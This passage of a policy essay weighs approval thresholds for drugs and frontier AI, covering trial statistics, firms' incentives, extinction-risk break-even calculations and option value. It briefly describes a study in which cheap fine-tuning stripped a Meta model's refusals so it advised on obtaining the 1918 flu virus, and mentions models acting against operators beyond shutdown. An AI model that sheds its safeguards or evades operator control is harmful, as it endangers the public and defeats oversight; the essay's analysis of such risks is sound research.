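With 1,027 patients per arm, *d* is 2.83 and the halfway point is 1.42. The ratio of the error costs is 0.71/0.07, or about 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.32. Dividing that by 2.83 gives 0.82, and subtracting 0.82 from the halfway point gives a cut-off of about 0.60. Montazerhodjat and Lo report 0.587, compared with the customary 1.96. The small difference between 0.60 and 0.587 probably comes from rounding in the weights. At 0.587, a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of passing and a working one has a 1.2% chance of failing.

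The 27.9% is the share of useless drugs that win approval. If half the drugs tested work, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. The threshold is still very lenient. By the basic rule, the regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if the probability that it is useless is at most 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%.

### The results for other diseases

| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Best false-approval rate | Chance that a working drug passes |
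|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 98.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

For 20 of the 25 diseases, the best rate is above the customary 2.5%, though it exceeds 10% for only five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reports similar results as ranges, including 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

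The threshold for prostate cancer is strict mainly because a trial with 2,414 patients per arm can make both errors rare. The weights on approving a useless drug and refusing a good one are close, at 0.07 and 0.05, and if they were equal, the best threshold for a trial of that size would still be only about 1.5%. The severity of 0.05 is also an average over everyone living with prostate cancer, most of whom are not close to death. A drug for advanced prostate cancer would deserve a more lenient threshold, but the 2010 data did not separate the stages.

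Montazerhodjat and Lo also started from the customary trial design, with a 2.5% false-approval rate and a 90% chance of passing a working drug, and calculated what kind of disease it would be the best choice for. In their model, that disease is rare and mild, with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is less than a third of the weight they gave to side effects.

The model can also estimate the cost of a wrong threshold. For pancreatic cancer, the best design has an expected cost of about 690. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 in the same trial increases this to about 1,930, because the regulator would refuse 19% of effective drugs. If researchers also roughly doubled the trial to 2,090 patients per arm, the cost would fall to about 920. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a strict threshold does much less harm when the trial is large enough for effective drugs to meet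 it.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Several of the model's inputs are guesses, and the result for pancreatic cancer is sensitive to them. The table below shows how the best design, calculated with Montazerhodjat and Lo's formulas, changes when one assumption is varied at a time. The first two rows are their own results, and the rest are illustrations.

| Assumption for pancreatic cancer | Best false-approval rate |
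|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% |
| 60% of tested drugs work, instead of 50% | 51.2% |
| 30% of tested drugs work | 11% |
| Side effects are twice as costly | 13% |
| A working drug removes half the burden of the disease | 13% |
| A working drug removes a tenth of the burden | 3.6% |
| A working drug has twice the effect on patients' results | 6% |

If more than 50% of tested drugs work, the cut-off is below zero. At 60%, for example, the regulator would approve a drug even when patients who took it did very slightly worse than those who did not. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention this case as a reason for the FDA to use what it knows about a drug before the trial. But a regulator with good information could just as well start with a rate below 50%. Only about 25–30% of drugs get through Phase 3, according to the FDA's guide, though some of those that fail may have worked.

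The largest problem is how Montazerhodjat and Lo value a working drug. They count the whole burden of pancreatic cancer as the loss from rejecting such a drug, as if it were a cure. Yet they also assume that it improves patients' results by an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Most new cancer drugs extend life by months. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best threshold would be 3.6%, not much above the customary threshold.

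The best threshold also depends on the single effect size the model assumes. Researchers can detect a larger effect with fewer patients, so they have less reason to tolerate false approvals to keep the trial short. If the drug's effect on patients' results were twice as large, the best trial would need about 560 patients per arm and the best false approval rate would fall to 6%. In practice nobody knows the effect in advance, so a more realistic model would include a range of effect sizes.

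Using 0.07 as the cost of side effects for every drug is also crude, because some drugs cause nausea and others damage the liver. Early trials often reveal how severe a drug's side effects are, and the paper acknowledges that a regulator could use that information to set a separate cost for each drug.

Researchers can also ask patients how they weigh harms against benefits. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) asked heart-failure patients to choose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. The team, which included Lo and several FDA staff, used the answers in place of the disease statistics. For a trial with 600 patients per arm, the best false-approval rate was 3.2%, and for the more cautious patients it could be below 2.5%. Although heart failure is a serious disease,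 the result is much closer to the customary standard than the figures for the deadliest cancers. Device makers and the FDA paid for the study.

### How firms respond to a lower bar

Montazerhodjat and Lo treat the mix of drugs entering trials as fixed, although it depends on how hard it is to win approval.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thought this assumption made the study's estimate of the harm from strictness too low. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, he praised the study but pointed out that it leaves out drug loss. A lower approval threshold would bring back some of the lost drugs.

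A lower approval threshold would also attract applications for bad drugs. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing and a working drug has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a firm that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by testing it, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the firm would gain $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every working one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

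Testing a useless drug is profitable on average when its chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the trials. Bates and colleagues used $50 million as a low estimate of that cost and applied the rule to several standards the FDA might use. The first two rows below follow from their figures, and the last two extend the same arithmetic.

| Standard of proof | Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit above which testing it pays |
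|---|---|---|
| Two trials at 2.5% each | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial at 0.5% | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One trial at 2.5% | 2.5% | $2 billion |
| One trial at 27.9% | 27.9% | About $180 million |

Under the two-trial standard, the gamble makes sense only for the rarest blockbusters, but a 27.9% threshold would make it worthwhile for almost any drug that would sell. Bates and colleagues criticize Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat on this point, warning that much looser standards could lead firms to test many unpromising drugs.

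This would undermine the assumption that half the tested drugs work. Suppose the lower bar attracted enough weak drugs that 20 useless ones entered trials for every one that worked. With a 27.9% threshold, about 85% of approved drugs would then be useless. Under Montazerhodjat and Lo's formulas, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would fall to about 2.5%, which is the customary standard. The ratio of 20 to 1 is only an example, but it shows that firms' responses could eliminate the case for a lower bar.

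The response may be weaker in practice because firms rarely know that a drug is useless, insurers may not pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, and patients can sue. Bates and colleagues acknowledge these limits but point out that companies have a huge stock of abandoned drugs they could try again. The economist Aleksey Tetenov made a similar calculation and concluded that a false-approval rate of up to 15% would still deter firms from testing a useless drug of average value.

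*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models both the good drugs that a strict standard drives away and the bad drugs that a loose one attracts. Firms in the model know how good their product is, and choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. At a critical approval threshold, a firm whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatment would break even. A lower threshold is stricter, and below the critical one only firms with better drugs apply, so tightening the standard further prevents no false approvals and only loses good drugs. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one.

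For such a firm, the critical threshold is roughly its costs divided by its expected revenue. Hossain and colleagues found that the common 5% standard is about right for drugs with typical revenues. For a cancer drug expected to earn $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%. A fixed cost of about $650 million, or 13% of the revenue, accounts for most of that threshold.

That fixed cost explains much of the difference from Bates and colleagues, because it includes research and development, whereas the $50 million covers only the final trials. A firm deciding whether to start a new research programme has to consider the full amount. But a firm with an abandoned drug has already spent the research money, so only the cost of the trials can deter it. A lower approval threshold is therefore riskier when firms have many such drugs.

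Together, these studies support a more lenient standard for deadly diseases than for mild ones, because changes such as a larger effect or a weaker pool of drugs would shift the thresholds for all diseases in the same direction. They do not support any particular number. Applying a rate of 27.9% to every pancreatic cancer drug would be reckless unless the regulator also screened out weak candidates, for example by requiring good evidence from earlier trials.

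### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods

In January 2026 the FDA took a small step towards this way of thinking with *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance that does not bind the agency or drug companies. It explains how a company may use Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a trial. The company starts with a prior, a statement of what earlier evidence suggests about the drug, and combines it with the trial data to calculate the probability that the drug works.

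A trial might then succeed if the probability of benefit is above some level, such as 97.5%, which allows at most a 2.5% probability of harm. Under the basic rule, this level is right if *B*/(*B* + *L*) is 0.025, meaning that a false approval does 39 times as much harm as a false refusal. Montazerhodjat and Lo's weights for pancreatic cancer would require only about a 9% probability of benefit.

The draft does not go nearly that far. *FDA's Bayesian Guidance* (2026), a summary by the statistics company Cytel, describes one option as setting the required probability so that the false-approval rate stays at a conventional level. When a drug company borrows data from outside the trial, the draft accepts that this "may not be applicable or appropriate". The drug company may then propose a required probability directly or, in some cases, justify it by weighing benefits against risks. This last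 option leaves room for calculations like those of Montazerhodjat and Lo.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is wise. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, welcomes the draft. He thinks a conventional false-approval rate means little when there is already good evidence that a drug works, because that rate assumes the drug does nothing. He also discusses a more sceptical article by Scott Evans and three colleagues, who worry that companies will choose priors that favour their own drugs. Gelman replies that companies already choose much of a trial's design, and that reviewers can check how much the prior affects the result. The sceptics' concern is still reasonable, since a company that can raise the starting probability that its drug works needs less evidence from the trial.

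### Approve, refuse or wait

So far the regulator has had to say yes or no once the trial is over, but it can also decide beforehand whether the result is worth waiting for. Kaivanto's model of AI regulation, which comes from signal detection theory, covers this choice. Engineers and psychologists use the theory to study how well an observer can tell a signal from noise.

In the model, a test gives each product a score that tends to be higher for harmful products. The regulator refuses products that score above a cut-off. As in the drug model, *d* is the distance between the average scores of the two kinds of product, in standard deviations. Kaivanto uses it as a measure of the test's discriminating power. Let *R* be the expected cost of false refusal divided by the expected cost of false approval:

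*R* = (probability harmless × cost of refusing a harmless product) ÷ (probability harmful × cost of approving a harmful one).

The best cut-off is then

*d*/2 + ln(*R*)/*d*.

When false approval is much worse than false rejection, *R* is close to zero and the cut-off is so low that almost every product would fail, so the regulator might as well refuse at once. When *R* is very large, almost every product would pass, so the regulator might as well approve at once. In between, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Kaivanto compares the three zones to red, green and amber traffic lights.

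The width of the middle zone depends on how well the test distinguishes harmful products from harmless ones. Suppose a regulator refuses a product at once if even a harmless one would have less than a 1% chance of passing, and approves it at once if even a harmful one would have less than a 1% chance of failing.

| Discriminating power, *d* | Refuse at once if false approval has at least this many times the expected cost | Approve at once if false refusal has at least this many times the expected cost |
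|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 770 | 770 |

With a poor test, a moderate difference between the costs of the two errors is enough to decide whether to approve, because no likely result would be strong enough to change the decision. With a good test, it is worth waiting for the result unless the difference is enormous. If the test can't distinguish safe products from unsafe ones at all, waiting for the result is never worthwhile, and the regulator should avoid whichever error has the higher expected cost. The case for waiting to see how a frontier AI model performs in safety tests therefore depends on how good those tests are.

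Kaivanto uses this to explain why debates about AI become polarised. People who do not trust the science act as if *d* were zero. Those who mainly fear harm from AI then want to stop it, while those who mainly fear losing its benefits want no restrictions. No new study will change either group's mind. He also argues that regulators should not ignore a risk just because its probability is below some fixed level, since a small probability can still matter if the possible loss is large enough.

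The model gives a reason for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a new product under supervision, on a limited scale and usually for about six months. Britain's financial regulator popularized the term in 2016, and by 2024, 142 sandboxes were active worldwide. Restricting the number of users limits the harm a bad product can do, which keeps *R* in the middle zone. The trial also produces evidence that makes it easier to tell good products from bad ones. In 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI systems that count as medical devices.

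However, Kaivanto considers sandboxes unsuitable for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build other products on. To calculate *R*, a regulator has to list the ways a product might go wrong and estimate the harm from each. This is possible for a tool that reads X-rays but not for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything that people might do with it, especially those who intend harm. Such models also spread easily across borders, and people can run some of them on their own computers.

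This is a stronger objection to the formula than to limited release. A regulator that can't estimate *R* for a foundation model can't use the formula to justify approving or refusing it, but must still decide what to do. Releasing the foundation model only to a few supervised users would still reduce the number of people who could misuse it, provided that nobody can copy it. Kaivanto allows that another theory could justify a sandbox for foundation models. He also expects interest groups to dispute the costs and probabilities even for simpler products, and thinks his model is mainly useful for showing regulators which quantities they need to argue about.

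## How the size of an AI catastrophe moves the threshold

Someone can accept all the drug evidence on the harm from delay and still want a much stricter threshold for frontier AI. The usual reason is that a bad drug kills some of the people who take it, while a sufficiently dangerous AI model might kill nearly everyone.

### Why the lesson from drugs might reverse

Vioxx was one of the FDA's most harmful approvals, and the highest estimates imply that it killed about 60,000 Americans. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, more than 100,000 times as many. Under the basic rule, the threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so a loss of that size makes almost any risk unacceptable unless the benefits are also enormous.

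The victims would also include people who never chose the product. Patients could have declined Vioxx, even if they were badly informed, but nobody could decline a pandemic designed with an AI model's help. The threat of lawsuits may have kept device makers careful, but it offers little protection here, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. However, refusing approval also harms people who had no choice, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives. So the lack of consent is a good reason not to leave the decision to developers and their customers, but a weaker reason for a regulator to refuse approval.

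Later successes can't make up for approving an AI system that causes human extinction. If the FDA approves 50 drugs in a year and two turn out to be harmful, the other 48 can still leave patients better off overall, and the agency can learn from the two failures. After an extinction, no one would be left to benefit from other approvals or learn from the mistake. Small risks also accumulate. If each approval carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 approvals. At 0.1% each, the chance would be about 90%.

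The basic rule still works for a decision nobody can repeat. But the loss has to include everything later products would have contributed, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to risk everyone's life for a better average result.

### How much a delay has to reduce the risk

A huge possible loss doesn't justify a delay by itself, because the delay may do nothing to prevent it. Let *D* be the number of lives that a delay for review costs and *N* the number that a catastrophe would take. On average, the delay saves lives if

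(probability of catastrophe without review − probability with review) × *N* > *D*.

Suppose that releasing a model a year later would cause one million deaths, because medical advances and other benefits would arrive a year late, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The delay is then worthwhile if the review lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Lowering it from 5% to 4.98% would be enough. The next table shows the threshold for other values of both death tolls. All the numbers are illustrative.

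| Lives lost through delay | Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1 million | 8 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| 62 million | 8 billion | About 1 in 130 |
| 1 million | 80 million | 1 in 80 |
| 62 million | 80 million | About 3 in 4 |

The figure of 62 million is roughly the number of people who die each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day when discussing the harm of waiting to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. A year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths only if the model could have prevented every death from the day of its release. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around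 the world. Saving one million lives would prevent about 1.6% of annual deaths, which would still be an extraordinary achievement for one year's progress.

Economic losses can also count towards *D*. A $1 trillion loss of output is equivalent to 100,000 lives at $10 million per life, a figure common in American policy, and to nearly 500,000 at the $2.1 million that Mulligan used for COVID-19 deaths.

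The rule depends on how much the review reduces the risk, so a high risk alone does not justify a delay. If the regulator would approve the AI model whatever it found, and nobody used the extra time to make the model safer, the delay would lead to a million deaths without reducing the risk, even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%. The same is true if another developer releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. As in Kaivanto's model, a regulator with nothing to gain from waiting should decide at once. Permanently refusing approval could still prevent a catastrophe, but it would also give up all the benefits of the AI model.

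Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, found a similar pattern in spending on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the calculation that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million. That is more than American output per person, which is about $85,000 a year. His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, half of it avoidable, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety each year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. But if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the avoidable risk, his formula implies that the best amount to spend is zero.

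### What experts estimate

The largest survey that Jones cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), asked more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets about existential risk from AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. The survey is now old for this field, because the respondents had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026.

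Individual views differ much more. Jones treats 1% over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. These probabilities differ by up to about a hundredfold, but how much the disagreement matters depends on how much harm a delay would do. The table below shows what share of the risk a review would have to eliminate to justify a year's delay, if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

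| Risk without review | If delay costs 1 million lives | If delay costs 62 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 16% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | Impossible |
| 0.01% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the delay causes one million deaths, even a rather poor review would justify it, whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%. If the delay causes 62 million deaths, the review has to be excellent at a 1% risk but only modestly useful at 10%.

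The experts estimated the risk from AI in general, so these percentages don't apply directly to a single model. If 50 models contributed equally to a 5% risk, each would add about 0.1%. Delaying only one of them would also do less harm than delaying them all, because people could use the other 49.

Nobody can check these estimates against past cases. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days they give a 10% chance of rain, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count. Researchers who are good at building AI may also be poor at forecasting its effects. The median doubled between versions of the survey question, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind. These problems are reasons to distrust the low estimates as well as the high ones. A regulator that ignored all the estimates would in effect be treating the risk as zero, an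 estimate with no better track record.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics of AI regulation have a more basic objection, which is that this kind of calculation resembles Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

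Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that fears of extinction can lead regulators to waste vast resources on imaginary dangers if they think a small chance of saving humanity justifies almost any sacrifice. The objection is strongest when the calculation includes people who have not been born. Someone who expects 10 quadrillion future people would accept a delay that causes one million deaths to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. No experiment could detect such a small change, so evidence would hardly matter, and anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could justify almost any restriction.

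The objection is much weaker if we count only people alive today, because the loss can't exceed eight billion lives. The required reduction is then 1 in 8,000, which is small but not absurdly so. However, no safety test could directly measure a difference that small either, so a supporter of delay could still simply assert that delay achieves it.

Broughel would require supporters of a policy to show that the problem exists and that their solution would work. The second requirement fits the break-even rule well, since a delay that doesn't reduce the risk is pure loss. The first is harder to apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once, because the clearest proof would come too late. Warning signs, such as a model giving useful instructions for making a pathogen, can provide earlier evidence. Broughel accepts strict precautions where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.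 His example is easy access to methods for producing dangerous pathogens. He therefore disagrees with supporters of pre-market approval mainly about how likely the danger is and how much evidence they have.

He also compares preventing risks through regulation with resilience, by which he means letting markets make society richer and better able to cope with whatever goes wrong. Resilience is clearly better in four of his eight scenarios, and prevention in none. This is weaker support for resilience than it sounds, because in those four scenarios either the danger is absent or no policy can achieve the desired result. In the other four, where a danger exists and regulation could help, he says that either approach might be better. His stronger point is that restrictions could hold back careful developers and leave AI development to hostile states and terrorists.

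### Precaution against the worst case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the precautionary principle in general but defended a version of it for catastrophes. Under the principle's strong form, regulators must avoid any step that creates a risk of harm until someone has shown that the step is safe. Sunstein objected in *Paralyzing Principle* that every choice has risks, so the principle would forbid every step, including doing nothing. Sunstein (2003) argued that the principle's supporters often overlook the wider effects of regulation, with drug regulation among his examples.

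But he also thought it made sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as people do with terrorism. Sunstein (2006), *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommended precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely but enormous harm. Politicians may delay precautions whose burdens are immediate and whose benefits come much later. And in some situations nobody can assign reliable probabilities, which economists call uncertainty rather than risk. Sunstein (2006), *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, treats irreversible harm under a separate principle, based on the value of keeping options open.

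The first two reasons correct for predictable mistakes and fit easily with the break-even rule, but under the third, the regulator lacks the probabilities the rule requires. It could instead compare the worst outcome of each choice and pick the least bad. By that standard, it should refuse to approve the model if only approval could lead to extinction. But Sunstein's objection to universal precaution applies if refusal could also lead to extinction, for example through an engineered pandemic that better AI would have stopped. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, so the regulator has to judge which is more likely.

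### Jones on growth and extinction

The break-even rule treats the benefits of AI as lives saved, but AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that. In his main model, society can adopt an AI technology that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but may kill everyone immediately. Adopting it is worthwhile if the risk is below

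1 − (expected welfare without AI ÷ expected welfare with AI if everyone survives).

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, but when γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. With γ at 2, this puts current well-being at 6 on a scale where infinite consumption would give 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore improve well-being by only one-sixth, and people would be risking all of their current well-being to get it.

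The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. The last column assumes that AI immediately makes consumption infinite, which Jones calls a singularity.

| Attitude to risk | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives matter much more than greater wealth when γ is 2 or 3. In the model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling doesn't limit this benefit, because living longer adds years of well-being rather than more consumption in each year.

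The survey medians of 5% and 10% are above the cut-offs for γ of 2 or 3 if AI only speeds up growth, but far below them if it also halves the death rate. Someone who thinks AI would mainly produce wealth should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure disease.

Giving more weight to future welfare can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones greatly reduces the discount on future welfare, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% without medical gains because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91% because future people would live longer too.

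Small changes in the risk can also reverse the decision. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI adds 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction. If that chance is 1% a year and γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years. At 2% a year, it should never start, for any value of γ in Jones's table. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up" and presents the model as a way to understand the trade-off.

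The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. It doesn't address whether waiting would make AI safer, which is what a regulator most needs to know. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses, and a 2025 correction found that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

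### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom reaches a much more permissive result by assuming a larger medical benefit. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy when

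(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence extended average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure has the same weakness as Pascal's mugging, because a speculative but enormous benefit outweighs almost any danger. In Jones's model, too, if γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption, which he found unappealing. A regulator that distrusts arguments based on tiny probabilities of huge losses should be equally suspicious of those based on speculative gains.

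The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could refuse the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, because the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people have less to lose by waiting for a safer one.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. In his next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and he calculates how long to wait.

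| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the safety work finishes soon if progress is very fast.

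In this model, waiting another year at a 5% risk is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about 2.3 percentage points, far more than 1 in 8,000. Most of the gap comes from how much Bostrom assumes people lose by waiting. In the model, 2.5% of the population dies each year, and anyone who dies while waiting loses the chance of a 1,400-year life.

That death rate is too high for the near future. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population each year. Putting the lower rate into his formula increases the best wait from eight months to about 11 years when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because death rates would rise as today's population aged, but the best wait would still be several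 years.

Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than launch on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results bring the average launch forward by two years, at a slightly higher risk.

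The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper feared that people would use it to support acceleration even though the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Many of the paper's scenarios do favour reaching superintelligence sooner than expected, which gives those people something to cite. But Bostrom counts only people alive today, leaves future generations for later work, and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. The pause he recommends also comes just before deployment, when a regulator with approval power would act.

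### Regulating the technology or its uses

A regulator can reduce the risk of catastrophe only if its powers cover the source of the danger. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that this requires regulating AI as a technology, including its research and development, as well as particular uses such as hiring or driving. A rule for medical software, for example, would not stop someone from using a general-purpose model to plan an attack. Models acquire abilities that their developers did not intend or expect, and nobody fully understands how they work. People can copy them cheaply and connect them to many other systems, and models increasingly act on their own.

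Arbel and colleagues begin with an experiment in which participants asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. The experiment shows that approving a model with its safeguards on may achieve little if anyone can download the model and remove them. As Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment does not show that the model could cause a pandemic.

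Arbel and colleagues accept that the benefits of AI could be enormous, but think uncertainty about both benefits and harms favours precaution, with oversight before release. Broughel prefers to consider each use separately, because rules that suit self-driving cars make little sense for military drones or deceptive content online. That approach works well for harms that depend on how people use a model, but less well for the danger that a model escapes human control or helps someone design a weapon, since the same model could do either whatever its developer sold it for.

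Broad controls can also increase the risk. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret or military projects or towards less cooperative countries, or could become a permanent ban. He thinks that allowing deployment only once a system meets safety standards is better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible standards could be difficult to write precisely enough. The break-even calculation should include these effects. Suppose a review lowers the probability of catastrophe from domestic models by 1 in 4,000, but drives enough work abroad to raise the probability from foreign models by 1 in 8,000. The net reduction is 1 in 8,000, which would only just balance a delay that causes one million deaths.

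## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The size of a possible loss is one reason for a strict threshold. Another is that some harms can't be stopped once they have begun, which can matter even when the loss is fairly small. A faulty update might shut down thousands of hospital computers for a day until engineers fix it. A leaked medical record harms only one person, but nobody can make it secret again.

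### What a regulator can take back

Although deaths from a drug are permanent, its approval can be reversed to prevent more. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx prevented further heart attacks, and FDA inspectors collected nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Whether anyone can take back an AI model depends on how the developer releases it. Many developers host their models on computers they control, and users send requests over the internet. A developer can switch off a hosted model, and a government can order it to. Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. People can make exact copies of the weights and keep them anywhere, so no inspector could collect them all.

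Switching off a hosted model doesn't undo all of its effects either. If someone has already used it to design a pathogen, they still have the design, and thieves who copied the weights can keep running them. People may also come to depend on a model. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that once secondary schools use language models, reversing this may be impossible even if students turn out to learn less. The extreme case is a loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer switch it off.

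### Option value

In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land worked out how irreversibility affects a decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument using a tract of land that its owner can develop now, develop in a second period or leave alone. Development is permanent, and the owner won't know how much the land is worth undeveloped until the second period. An owner who builds now can't use that knowledge, but one who waits can build if the undeveloped land turns out to be worth little and preserve it otherwise.

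Let *A* be the later benefit of developing the land, *B* the later benefit of preserving it, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The option value is

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]).

The first term is the owner's average payoff from choosing a use after learning the truth, and the second is the payoff from choosing in advance whichever use has the higher average. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the truth can always ignore it. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages and so left this value out.

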